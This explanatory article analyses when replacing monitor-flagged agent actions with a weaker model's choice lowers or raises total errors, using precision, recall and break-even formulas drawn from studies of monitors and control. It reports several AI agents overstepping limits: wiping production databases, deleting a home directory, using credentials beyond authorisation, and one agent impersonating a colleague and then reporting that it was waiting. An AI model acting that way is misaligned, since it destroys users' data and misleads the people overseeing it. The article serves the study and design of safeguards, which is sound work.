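# When deferring flagged actions to a weaker model lowers or raises an agent's total error rate

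## What it means to hand a flagged action to a weaker model

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as shell commands, file edits or calls to other software. Agents get some of these actions wrong, and on a live system a single wrong command can destroy data. Developers therefore often add a monitor, which may be a second model, a classifier or a set of rules, to check proposed actions and flag suspect ones before they run. One way to handle a flagged action is deferral, in which a less capable model looks at the same situation and chooses an action to run instead. Deferral lowers the agent's total error rate only if the weaker model errs less often than the stronger one on the cases the monitor flags, which may be quite unlike the agent's ordinary work.

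### From proposal to replacement

A database migration, which changes the structure of a database's tables, is a convenient example because one went badly wrong in July 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer reported that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, had reset a live database while repairing the schema of a personal project. According to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), the developer had connected the agent directly to the production database, the one the live website used, and had let it run commands on its own. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database toolkit Prisma, and gave the production database's address as the "shadow database".

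That one parameter caused the data loss. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, on Prisma's blog, that a shadow database is a scratch copy in which Prisma replays a project's migration history, and that the tool wipes it at the start of every run without asking. The wipe deleted all 22 tables, including the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

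If a monitor had been in place, it would have read the command, including the production address, after the stronger model (the one that normally acts) wrote it and before it ran. The monitor would also have read whatever else its designers let it see. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the monitor is a language model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations or the output of its tools. A monitor can also use fixed rules. Madden reports that since version 6.15, Prisma has refused its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a human consents.

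If the monitor flags the migration command, the surrounding software blocks it, sends the task and its history to the weaker model, and asks for the next action. The weaker model may give the address of an empty local database. Replacing a wrong action with a right one like this is called a repair. It may also give the production address again because it sees the same confusing configuration, or avoid the shadow database but choose `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes the database. If the original command was right, the weaker model may replace it with a wrong one, which is called a breakage. The software then runs the weaker model's action and adds the result to the history, and the stronger model continues.

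### Why the replacement might be weaker

Responding to a suspected mistake by handing the action to a model that makes more mistakes overall seems perverse, and some reasons for doing it are stronger than others. The most obvious reason is cost, though deferral saves little money. *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a study of switching models in the middle of a task, labels its two Claude models "low-cost" (Haiku 4.5) and "high-capability" (Opus 4.7). But in deferral, the stronger model has already produced its proposal by the time the monitor flags it, so the weaker model saves money only compared with a second attempt by the stronger one, and only on the flagged steps.

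Familiarity is a better reason, because people have often used the weaker model for longer and know more about where it fails. The developer in the migration case had something like this trust, complaining in a Reddit post excerpted by the AI Incident Database that "dumb models like 4.6 sonnet and gemini 3" had never wiped the database. The remark is weak evidence, because the excerpt doesn't indicate that those models ever faced a migration with access to the production address, and a clean record on other steps reveals little about this one.

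Sometimes the choice of model depends on permission, because an operator's rules may bar the stronger model from a kind of work but allow the weaker one to do it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a case in which Anthropic's software flagged a developer's job as risky and moved it from Claude Fable to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

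Researchers first studied handing flagged actions to a weaker model as a safeguard against models that might act harmfully on purpose. An honest mistake, by contrast, is a wrong action taken without any intent to cause harm. Anthropic uses the phrase more narrowly, for an agent that misjudges how far an action reaches, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. It separately lists "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. The broad sense covers both, which can be hard to tell apart in practice. Anthropic classes its own agents' attempts to run migrations on a production database as overeager, while the Opus 5 migration looks more like a misjudged target.

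Another clear case is the agent that took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a supplier of software to car rental firms. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the model afterwards wrote that it had guessed and skipped verification. The term excludes prompt injection, in which somebody plants malicious instructions in material the agent reads. On his weblog, the programmer Willison draws the same line between agents that do damage by accident and agents that an attacker has steered, and he worries more about the attacker.

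### Counting mistakes and flags

In an example with numbers invented for easy arithmetic, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are mistakes, and a monitor flags 60 of the mistakes and 45 of the correct actions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Correct actions | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All actions | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Five quantities follow from the table:

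- The base error rate, *e*, is the share of all actions that the stronger model gets wrong with no deferral: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Recall, *r*, is the share of its mistakes that the monitor flags: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- The false-alarm rate, *a*, is the share of its correct actions that the monitor flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- The flagged share, *f*, is the share of all actions that the monitor flags. It equals *e·r* + (1 − *e*)·*a*, here 0.06 + 0.045, or 10.5%.
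- Precision, *p*, is the share of flagged actions that are in fact mistakes. It equals *e·r* / *f*, here 60 of 105, or 57%.

Precision is the share of flagged actions that are wrong. In the table, 60 of the 105 flagged actions are wrong, and the weaker model might correct them. The other 45 are already right, so the weaker model can at best keep them right.

A monitor's accuracy, the share of all actions it sorts correctly, is a poor guide here. The monitor in the table sorts 915 of 1,000 actions correctly (60 flagged mistakes and 855 correct actions let through), for an accuracy of 91.5%. A monitor that never flags anything would score 90%. If the agent improves until only 10 of its 1,000 actions are mistakes, and recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, the monitor catches 6 mistakes and raises about 50 false alarms. Its precision falls to 11%, yet its accuracy rises to nearly 95%,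 which is now lower than the 99% for a monitor that never flags anything. When mistakes are rare, accuracy mostly measures how the monitor treats correct actions, because there are so many of them.

In Anthropic's tests, its monitor caught 83% of 52 real overeager actions (its recall) and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees (its false-alarm rate). Precision depends on the base rate of dangerous actions too, which Anthropic doesn't give. If one checked action in 100 were dangerous, these rates would imply a precision of about 68%. At one in 1,000, precision would be about 17%. The recall figure is also uncertain because it rests on roughly nine misses.

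Anthropic's monitor works in two stages. The quick first filter misses only 6.6% of dangerous actions but flags 8.5% of ordinary ones, so if one action in 100 were dangerous, about nine in ten flags would be false. The slower second stage removes most of those false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through. Deferring on the first filter's flags would therefore send the weaker model mostly correct actions. If the system deferred only after the second stage, the weaker model would get far fewer actions, and a much larger share of them would be real mistakes.

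Recall also depends on which actions are counted. Auto mode lets file reads and edits inside the project folder pass without consulting the classifier. If the base error rate covers every action the agent takes, a wrong edit inside the project counts as a mistake the monitor missed, and recall is lower than it would be in a test of checked actions alone.

### One action and the whole task

All these rates count single actions, but users mostly care whether the task came out right, and the two can differ widely. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a coding agent that had 11 repair jobs on one developer's software. Ten went smoothly. In the last, a clean-up step followed folders that were really pointers to the live working files and deleted about 48,000 of those files in under two minutes. The agent failed only one job in eleven, and its error rate per action was presumably even lower,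 but the developer lost the working files and the stored history needed to reconstruct them.

Small error rates add up over many actions. If each action in a task goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the rest, and any one mistake ruins the task, then a task of *n* actions fails with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1% and 50 actions, that is about 39%. Real tasks are usually more forgiving, because an agent that makes a bad edit often sees a test fail and corrects it. Mistakes also come in clusters, since an agent that confuses two databases can get several commands in a row wrong. The action error rate alone therefore doesn't determine the task failure rate, and a change that lowers one may leave the other unchanged.

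An error rate also counts every error equally, however much harm it does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm from 0 to 10, where 0 is a reversible slip such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. Deferral could prevent five overwritten scratch files, cause the loss of one database, and still lower the total error rate. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety pipeline had already flagged for review, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained unrequested harm of level 7 or above, against 6.3% of those in which users approved actions by hand. These percentages cannot stand in for *e*, because they count sessions, each of which may hold hundreds of actions, and the sample consists of sessions that already looked suspicious.

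Deferral in the strict sense also replaces only the flagged action, whereas in a handover the weaker model takes over the rest of the task. Most experiments on switching between models study handovers. In *The Handoff Tax*, one model starts a programming task and another takes over after a preset number of steps, whether or not anything has gone wrong. *Handoff Debt* (2026) likewise interrupts 75 programming tasks at a total of 181 preset points and has successor models continue from there. The successor must work out what its predecessor was doing and then make every remaining decision. In deferral, a weaker model that replaces one migration command has to understand the situation only well enough to choose that command. The stronger model then resumes from the state that command produced. Applying results about handovers to deferral requires accounting for these differences.

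### Compared with what

Deferral can look good or bad depending on what would otherwise have happened to the flagged action. Anthropic says its monitor's 17% miss rate is a large improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step back for someone who carefully reviews every command. Human review may also be less reliable than people suppose. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session with one clearly dangerous command planted among the permission requests. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

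The most natural baseline for deferral is to let the flagged action run. The stronger model then makes all the errors on flagged cases, which are 60 of the 105 in the table, and any replacement has to make fewer. This baseline is realistic where the monitor only keeps a log, or where users approve nearly everything it flags.

Blocking is harder to score. If the software blocks the migration command and does nothing more, the database survives but the schema stays broken. Someone has to decide beforehand whether an undone step counts as an error. If it never does, blocking beats every form of deferral by definition, and an agent that did nothing would have a perfect record. If it always does, blocking a correct action because of a false alarm counts as an error, and blocking scores far worse than it would seem to a user who only has to press a key. In auto mode, the agent usually continues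 after a block. It receives the refusal with a reason and looks for another way. The software turns to a human only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. This gives the stronger model a second attempt, which should be compared separately.

Better tools and narrower access lower the base error rate before any monitor intervenes, and a developer can combine them with deferral or blocking. Madden argues that disasters of this kind are failures of the tool more than of the agent, and Prisma 8 accordingly does not use a shadow database. The argument comes from the vendor, but an agent clearly cannot fill in the shadow database parameter wrongly if the tool no longer has one. Antipov puts much of the blame on unrestricted access and recommends separate test databases and read-only rights by default.

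A fair test of deferral has to subtract the errors the weaker model introduces from the errors it fixes. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, study when an agent should call for help, and they measure the value of help against what the agent would have produced alone. For tasks with a checkable answer, they count help as beneficial only when the agent's own answer was wrong and the assisted one was right. Every other outcome counts as zero. That suits a helper that is more reliable than the agent, such as a clinician or a database engine. With a weaker model as the helper, this measure would miss the errors it introduces, since a correct migration turned into a wrong one would score the same as no change.

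Kiyani and colleagues also point out that nobody learns whether help would have mattered unless the agent asks for it. Deferral is easier to examine because every flagged case produces both the stronger model's proposal and the weaker model's replacement, and a reviewer can compare the two even though only one runs.

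## Calculating the total error rate with and without deferral

Deferral changes only what happens on flagged actions. In the example of 1,000 actions, the monitor misses 40 of the stronger model's 100 mistakes, and these 40 occur with or without deferral. With deferral, the total number of errors is these 40 plus the number of the 105 flagged actions that the weaker model gets wrong.

### The new error rate

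Mistakes that the monitor misses make up *e*(1 − *r*) of all actions, and mistakes that it flags make up *e·r*. The flagged part also equals *f·p*, the flagged share times precision. Deferral takes out *f·p* and puts in *f·w*, where *w* is the share of flagged cases on which the weaker model's replacement is wrong:

new error rate = *e* − *f·p* + *f·w* = *e* − *f*(*p* − *w*)

Since *f* = *e·r* / *p*, an equivalent form is:

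new error rate = *e*[1 − *r*(1 − *w*/*p*)]

Deferral therefore lowers the total error rate exactly when *w* is below *p*. The monitor's precision, *p*, is also the stronger model's error rate on the flagged cases, so in the example the weaker model has to get fewer than 57% of them wrong. The condition does not include either model's average error rate over all its actions.

For given values of *w* and *p*, recall determines how much deferral changes the total error rate, but not whether it raises or lowers it. If *w* is half of *p*, deferral removes half of the errors on flagged cases, which reduces total errors by 30% when recall is 60% and by 10% when recall is 20%. If *w* is one and a half times *p*, deferral increases total errors by 30% and 10% at those same recall levels.

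Suppose the weaker model errs on 25% of actions, whether or not the monitor has flagged them. The stronger model errs on only 10%, so it would be the better choice for running the whole task. On the 105 flagged cases, though, the weaker model makes about 26 errors where the stronger model made 60. Adding the 40 mistakes the monitor missed gives a total of about 66 errors, down from 100. With the same monitor and flagged share, the total could range from 40, if the weaker model never erred on flagged cases, to 145, if it always did.

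In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues set up the same sum for cascades, in which a small model answers the easy inputs and passes the rest to a larger one. They add the first model's errors on the inputs it keeps to the second model's errors on the inputs it receives. They assume nothing about which model is more accurate, so the sum also applies to a system that defers to a weaker model. The good results reported for cascades transfer less well to such a system, because the second model in a cascade is usually the better one.

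The formula treats each action as right or wrong and assumes that replacing one action doesn't affect the others. The second assumption holds for separate exam questions but only roughly for an agent, because the replacement changes the state in which the stronger model chooses its next action. For example, a weaker model might fix a migration by creating a column under an unexpected name, which might make the stronger model's next three queries fail. The formula includes only the immediate effect on the flagged actions, not these later errors.

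### Repairs and breakages

The single rate *w* combines two different kinds of error. Let *u* be the weaker model's error rate on caught mistakes, meaning flagged actions that really were wrong, and let *v* be its error rate on false alarms, meaning flagged actions that were right. Then *w* is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind is:

*w* = *p·u* + (1 − *p*)·*v*

Substituting this into *p* − *w* gives:

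*p* − *w* = *p*(1 − *u*) − (1 − *p*)*v*

The weaker model repairs a share *p*(1 − *u*) of the flagged actions and breaks a share (1 − *p*)*v*. Deferral lowers the error rate when repairs outnumber breakages, that is, when *p*(1 − *u*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*v*. Replacing a wrong command with a different wrong command, or a correct command with another that works equally well, does not change the error rate.

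One can rearrange the same inequality to find the lowest precision at which deferral pays, the break-even precision:

*p* > *v* / (*v* + 1 − *u*)

Suppose the weaker model's error rate is still 25% on average over all 1,000 actions, but much higher on the actions the monitor flags. It gets 85% of the caught mistakes and 40% of the false alarms wrong. Both rates can be this high because flags tend to land on hard cases. The model repairs only 9 of the 60 caught mistakes and breaks 18 of the 45 false alarms, so total errors rise from 100 to 109. The break-even precision for this model is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%, but the monitor's precision is only 57%. This problem doesn't show in the 25% average because 181 of the 250 errors the model would make on the whole task fall on the 895 unflagged actions, which are never deferred to it.

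The closest published derivation concerns retries by the same model, not deferral to a weaker one. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) had LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and fairly weak model, answer 1,319 school mathematics questions. Hegde trained a detector to flag answers that looked wrong, then had the model retry the flagged questions and replaced its old answers with the new ones. Hegde proves that this helps only when the detector's precision exceeds *D* / (*R* + *D*), where *R* is the share of wrong flagged answers that the retry repairs and *D* is the share of correct flagged answers that it damages. In the deferral notation, *R* is 1 − *u* and *D* is *v*, so this threshold is identical to the one for deferral.

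The detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong, a precision of 87.6%. The retries corrected only 58 of the wrong answers and made 50 of the 67 correct ones wrong, so the break-even precision was 85.9% and the net gain was 8 questions. In terms of *w* and *p*, the model was wrong on 87.6% of the flagged questions the first time and on 86.1% the second. A gain that small could easily be chance, and it was not statistically significant. The breakdown is still useful because it shows that 108 answers changed between right and wrong, which the net figure of 8 does not show.

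Break-even precision can also differ greatly between models given the same treatment. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) interrupted four small models partway through mathematics problems and inserted a note rating their confidence in the latest step at either 10% or 95%. He compared the effects of the two notes separately for wrong steps and right steps. When the prompt also told the models to re-examine their work whenever confidence fell below half, Phi-4 reached the right answer from a wrong step 35 percentage points more often with the 10% note than with the 95% note, and its break-even precision was 20.5%. With the 10% note, Mistral-7B reached the right answer 2.5 points more often from wrong steps but 11 points less often from right ones, for a break-even precision of 81.4%.

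A monitor that is right half the time would therefore help one of these models and hurt the other. The Phi-4 figure is uncertain because it is based on only 18 correct starting points, and the measured harm was not statistically significant. Still, the break-even figures differ too much for a developer to use one from another system.

### Perfect flags and random flags

If precision is 100%, the monitor flags only mistakes, so deferral cannot add errors. The total error rate stays the same if every replacement is also wrong, and falls by *e·r*, the share of all actions that are mistakes the monitor catches, if every replacement is right.

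Fixed rules can come close to this. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), rule-based checks raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while a monitor that looked for unusual behaviour raised 11. However, when no events occur in *n* trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is nearly 5%. If one run in 100 went wrong and the checks caught 60% of those, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean that only about 11% of flagged runs had actually gone wrong. The evidence is stronger for one check that flagged none of the 1,825 healthy runs in the study's labelled data, which limits its false-alarm rate to roughly 0.16%. That check flagged 46% of runs with corrupted context and 44% of runs stuck in a loop, but none of the runs with other kinds of fault that the study introduced. Deferring on its flags would therefore be fairly safe but would not reduce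 most kinds of error.

High precision with incomplete recall also occurs when agents check their own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) covers ten command-line agents. When an agent's own verification reported an error, the report was correct 93% of the time on average, but many wrong solutions produced no such report. At that precision, deferral would lower the error rate if the weaker model failed on less than 93% of the flagged cases.

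The 93% precision depends heavily on how often the agents' initial solutions were wrong. About 10% of correct solutions also received an error report, so if the averages described a single agent, more than half of its initial solutions must have been wrong. If only one solution in ten were wrong, the same false-alarm rate and a recall of 60% would give a precision of about 41%.

Even perfect precision helps little if the replacement rarely corrects mistakes. Hegde estimates that perfect flagging, with the same number of retries and the same 12.3% repair rate, would have added about 66 correct answers on the 1,319 questions. Doubling the repair rate with the existing detector would have added about as many. These figures are uncertain because a better detector would flag different mistakes, which might be easier or harder to repair.

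At the opposite extreme, a monitor that flags actions at random has a precision equal to the base error rate *e*. The flagged cases are then a representative sample of all cases, so the weaker model's error rate on them is its average rate. If the weaker model is worse than the stronger model on average, random deferral adds errors. In the example, 105 random flags would catch about 10 or 11 of the stronger model's mistakes, but the weaker model would make about 26 errors on the flagged cases, raising the total to about 116. With the real monitor's flags, deferring to the same weaker model lowered the total to 66.

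Hegde ran a version of this comparison on 400 questions set aside for development. Retrying the flagged questions raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, while retrying the same number of randomly chosen questions lowered it by 2.7. The result fits the calculation, but Hegde had also used these questions to adjust the detector and did not repeat the comparison on the test questions.

Intervening on every case gives the same precision as flagging at random. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution written by a Mistral model for each of 500 arithmetic problems and had it solve them again. On their own, Llama had been right 84% of the time and Mistral 35%. Mistral's solutions led Llama to fix 32 answers and spoil 114, which lowered its accuracy to 67%. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 answers and spoiled 10. Llama's test was not strictly deferral,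 because Llama still wrote the final answer after seeing Mistral's solution. But its counts imply a break-even precision of about 41%, and with no monitor to select cases, only 16% of the answers Llama reconsidered were wrong.

### Why a better agent makes deferral a worse bargain

A real monitor's accuracy falls somewhere between perfect and random, and odds are a convenient way to measure where. The odds of a mistake are the number of mistakes divided by the number of correct actions. Among all 1,000 actions, they are 100 to 900, or 1/9. Among the flagged actions, they are 60 to 45, or 4/3, which is 12 times higher. This factor of 12 equals the monitor's recall divided by its false-alarm rate, *r*/*a* (60% over 5%). Statisticians call it the likelihood ratio.

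The requirement that *w* be below *p* becomes, in odds, a requirement on the monitor:

*r*/*a* > [*w* / (1 − *w*)] · [(1 − *e*) / *e*]

If the weaker model errs on 25% of flagged cases, *w* / (1 − *w*) is 1/3. With a base error rate of 10%, (1 − *e*) / *e* is 9. Deferral therefore lowers the total error rate if the monitor's likelihood ratio is above 1/3 × 9 = 3. The monitor's ratio is 12, well above that threshold.

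Now suppose the developer upgrades the stronger model and it makes only 20 mistakes per 1,000 actions. The monitor keeps its recall of 60% and its false-alarm rate of 5%, and the weaker model still errs on 25% of flagged cases. The monitor catches 12 mistakes and raises 49 false alarms, so its precision drops to about 20%. The weaker model makes about 15 errors on the 61 flagged actions, and the monitor misses 8 mistakes. The total is about 23 errors, compared with 20 without deferral. The required likelihood ratio has risen from 3 to just over 16, while the monitor's ratio is still 12. At these rates, deferral raises the total error rate once the stronger model makes fewer than about 27 mistakes per 1,000 actions.

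The upgrade cut the number of flagged mistakes, which deferral to the weaker model could correct, from 60 to 12. The number of flagged correct actions, which deferral could turn into mistakes, rose only from 45 to 49.

How soon the bargain turns bad depends on *u* and *v* separately. A constant *w* of 25% makes sense if the weaker model errs equally often on caught mistakes and on false alarms. A different model could err on 40% of caught mistakes and only 5% of false alarms, which also gives a *w* of 25% with the original agent. After the upgrade, most flagged cases are false alarms, which this model handles well, so its *w* falls to about 12% and deferral cuts the errors from 20 to about 15. The requirement in terms of the two rates is:

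*r*/*a* > [*v* / (1 − *u*)] · [(1 − *e*) / *e*]

With this second model, deferral lowers the total error rate until the agent makes fewer than about 7 mistakes per 1,000 actions. Deferring to this model also helps less as the agent improves, removing 34% of the original agent's errors but only 24% of the better agent's. A developer who knows only *w* could not tell these two models apart before the upgrade.

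The results in these examples depend mostly on the factor (1 − *e*) / *e*. Reitich calculates that it rises from 3 when a system is right 75% of the time to 19 when it is right 95% of the time. If the second step applies to every case, at 95% accuracy no repair rate can make up for a breakage rate above 1 in 19.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B improved when asked to revise its answers, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus got slightly worse, on the same mathematics test that Hegde used. Llama started with only 17% of its answers right. Revision spoiled 19% of those and fixed 35% of the wrong ones, for a net gain of 337 correct answers. Phi started with 92% right. Revision spoiled only 2.5% of its right answers (31 of 1,220) and fixed 27% of its wrong ones (27 of 99), for a net loss of 4 correct answers. Phi had so many more right answers than wrong ones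 that the small spoilage rate outweighed the much larger repair rate. At Llama's rates, revision would have fixed about 35 of Phi's answers and spoiled about 233. About half of Phi's reasoning traces hit a length limit before they finished, so its rates might have been different without that limit.

Experiments on agents show a similar pattern at the level of whole tasks. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a small critic model trained to predict when an agent was about to fail. When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the last action and let the agent retry or added a warning to the agent's history. The critic ranked failures above successes 94% of the time. On a question-answering benchmark where the agents succeeded on more than half of the tasks, no form of intervention improved on leaving them alone, and the success rate of one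 agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell by at least 25 percentage points.

In a 50-task pilot on simulated household tasks with the agent Qwen-3-8B, intervention rescued about 12% of failing tasks and ruined about 56% of successful ones. At those rates, intervention breaks even when the agent fails about 82% of the time. The agent failed about 89% of the time, so the calculation predicted a gain, and on the full 202 tasks the best method raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The failure rate doesn't fully explain the results, because another agent with an even higher success rate than MiniMax on the question-answering benchmark lost between 0 and 4 points. Vasudev and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how well each agent handles correction partway through a task.

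These calculations all hold the monitor's rates fixed while the agent changes, which probably makes deferral look better than it is in one respect. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), models checking other models' answers missed a larger share of the errors when the answers came from a stronger model. A strong model's wrong answer tends to follow consistently from an early mistake, without the obvious contradictions of a weak model's. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a checker, working without an answer key, whose rate of catching wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them grew stronger. If recall in the upgrade example fell by the same factor, from 60% to 15%, the monitor would catch 3 of the 20 mistakes and still raise 49 false alarms, and deferral would increase the total from 20 mistakes to about 30.

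The remaining mistakes may also be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction. The hypothesis is about models correcting themselves, but if it also holds for a weaker model correcting a stronger one's mistakes, *u* would rise with each upgrade.

However, the checkers in *Variation in Verification* also accepted correct answers slightly more often when a stronger model had written them, so they raised fewer false alarms. In the upgrade example, deferral would again lower the total error rate if the false-alarm rate fell below about 3.7% and recall stayed at 60%. A developer can also retune the monitor or replace the weaker model when the stronger one changes. The calculation is a reason not to keep the old arrangement on the assumption that it still helps.

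### Moving the flagging threshold

Most monitors score how suspicious an action looks, and the developer sets the threshold for flagging it. Lowering the threshold raises recall, but it also raises the false-alarm rate and usually lowers precision. It also changes *w*, because the weaker model receives a different set of cases. A developer therefore can't adjust recall while holding *w* and *p* fixed, although the formula might suggest otherwise.

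Suppose the monitor in the example can run at three settings, with 105 flags as the middle one. The numbers are again invented.

| Setting | Mistakes flagged | Correct actions flagged | Recall (*r*) | Precision (*p*) | Weaker model's error rate (*w*) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 0 | 0 | 0% | – | – | 100 |
| Strict | 40 | 10 | 40% | 80% | 30% | 75 |
| Middle | 60 | 45 | 60% | 57% | 25% | 66 |
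| Loose | 80 | 220 | 80% | 27% | 18% | 75 |

The weaker model's error rate falls as the threshold loosens, because most of the added cases are actions that were already right, and in this example it makes fewer errors on those. At every setting *w* is below *p*, so deferring gives a lower total error rate than not deferring. The loose setting is still a poor choice, because it catches twice as many mistakes as the strict one but ends with the same total error rate.

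The effect of loosening the threshold depends only on the added flags. Moving from strict to middle flags 55 more actions. The stronger model got 20 of them wrong and the weaker model gets 11 wrong, so the total falls by 9. Moving from middle to loose flags another 195 actions. The stronger model got 20 of these wrong and the weaker model gets 29 wrong, so the total rises by 9. Loosening the threshold is worthwhile only while the weaker model errs less often than the stronger one on the newly flagged actions, and the overall *w* can stay below *p* even after that stops being true.

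Measured thresholds behave similarly. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a detector for customer-service agents that quietly leave a task unfinished. It caught 57.6% of failed runs when allowed to flag 5% of successful ones, 63.2% when allowed to flag 10%, and 70.8% when allowed to flag 20%. Precision was above 96% at all three settings, but only because 87% of the test runs had failed. They calculate that if 5% of runs failed in actual use, precision would be 38% at the first setting and 25% at the second. The same arithmetic gives about 16% at the third.

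The flags that each looser setting adds are much less accurate than these averages. At a 5% failure rate, only about 6% of the runs added between the strictest setting and the middle one would be failures, and only about 4% of those added between the middle and the loosest. A weaker model would have to be wrong less often than that on the added runs to justify flagging them. The exact figures are uncertain because the data contained only 21 successful runs for measuring false alarms, and the detector judges whole runs instead of single actions. But a monitor's first flags are generally its most accurate, so a weaker model that lowers the error rate on the most suspicious few per cent of actions may raise it on the next few.

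Tightening the threshold makes real mistakes a larger proportion of the flagged actions, which moves *w* towards *u*, the weaker model's error rate on those mistakes. If the most suspicious cases are also the hardest, *u* may rise too. Precision and *w* then rise together, and the gap between them may widen or narrow. A value of *w* measured at one threshold is therefore a poor guide to its value at another, and a developer who moves the threshold has to measure *w* again on the new set of flagged cases.

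## The case for deferring: some mistakes are easy to avoid

A useful monitor flags actions on which the stronger model does badly, so a weaker model can do worse on those actions than on ordinary work and still reduce errors. In the example of 1,000 actions, the weaker model's error rate could double from 25% to 50% on flagged actions, and deferral would still lower the total.

How much harder the flagged cases are for the weaker model depends on why the stronger model got them wrong. Some errors are slips on steps the model can normally do, such as typing a wrong path or skipping a check. Others are mistakes of competence, on steps it can't do reliably. Slips can happen on easy steps, which the weaker model has a good chance of getting right. But if the stronger model failed because it lacked the ability to do the step, the weaker model will usually fail too.

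Deferral can lower the total error rate even if slips are a minority of the caught mistakes. Suppose the weaker model repairs 75% of the slips the monitor catches but only 5% of the mistakes of competence, and replaces the correct action with a wrong one in 25% of the false alarms. In the example, it then introduces about 11 errors among the 45 correct actions the monitor flagged, and it repairs as many if about a fifth of the 60 caught mistakes are slips. If it introduces errors in 40% of the false alarms, slips have to be a little over a third of the caught mistakes for the repairs to equal the new errors.

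The share of flagged mistakes that a weaker model could avoid depends on the type of monitor. A rule that flags a missing file or a command repeated five times requires no expertise to apply, and it often finds mistakes that a weaker model could avoid. A monitor that flags any action it can't interpret may flag harder cases.

### How common slips are

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Looking up Alex in the staff directory would have been a better first step, and it takes little skill.

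To see how often failures start this way, Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the first fault that led to each failure. Most of the runs were on question-answering tasks.

| Kind of first fault | What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The agent chose wrongly although it had adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabrication | It asserted a fact or result it had never observed, or made up an input | 25 | 26% |
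| Integration | It misread or dropped an observation | 10 | 11% |
| Coordination | A handoff between agents went wrong | 8 | 8% |
| Interface | A tool or its connection failed | 7 | 7% |
| Specification | The task description was defective from the start | 4 | 4% |
| Environment | An external system caused the fault | 1 | 1% |

The fabrications and misread observations look most like slips, and together they account for 37% of the runs. In some fabrications, the agent passed a tool a placeholder such as "path_to_local_copy" instead of a real path. Almost any model that can list a folder could have found the path. Other fabrications may be harder to avoid, because an agent may invent a search result after failing to find the real one, and a weaker model would probably fail too.

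It is unclear how many errors in the largest class, wrong decisions, were easy to avoid, because a decision can be hard even with adequate information. In chess, both players can see the whole board, and the weaker one still usually loses. A weaker model could repair a large share of agent faults if most of these wrong decisions were slips, but that share would stay nearer 37% if few were.

These shares are rough. A language model, Claude, did the labelling, and Wang and colleagues report no check of its agreement with human annotators, though they expect that such a check might change some labels. The mix also varies by system, with fabrications starting 39% of the failures in one and 7% in another. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out slips that the agents corrected themselves.

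In the same data, repeated actions and skipped checks appear as symptoms of underlying problems. Of the 95 runs, 33 involved repeated steps and 44 had missing or incomplete verification; some runs had both. The repetition often began with a wrong belief, so a weaker model may not fix it just by choosing a different, sensible action. In one of the systems, a coordinating agent noticed loops and changed the plan, but it kept the belief that had caused the loop, and the loop came back in another form. A weaker model could easily keep the wrong belief too.

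In *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify individual actions before they run, which is closer to what a monitor does. Their classes include repeating an action, attempting an illegal one, acting before a precondition holds, and failing to act once it holds. In a simulated household, for example, an agent might put a plate on the counter before cleaning it.

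One system warns the agent of a possible error but leaves it to work out the right action. The warnings improved the pass rate by about 15% on average across four benchmarks and three agents. This suggests that many of the errors were slips, since the agents could choose better once warned. It is also a reason to let the stronger model try again. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, which are well behind current models, so today's agents may make fewer slips.

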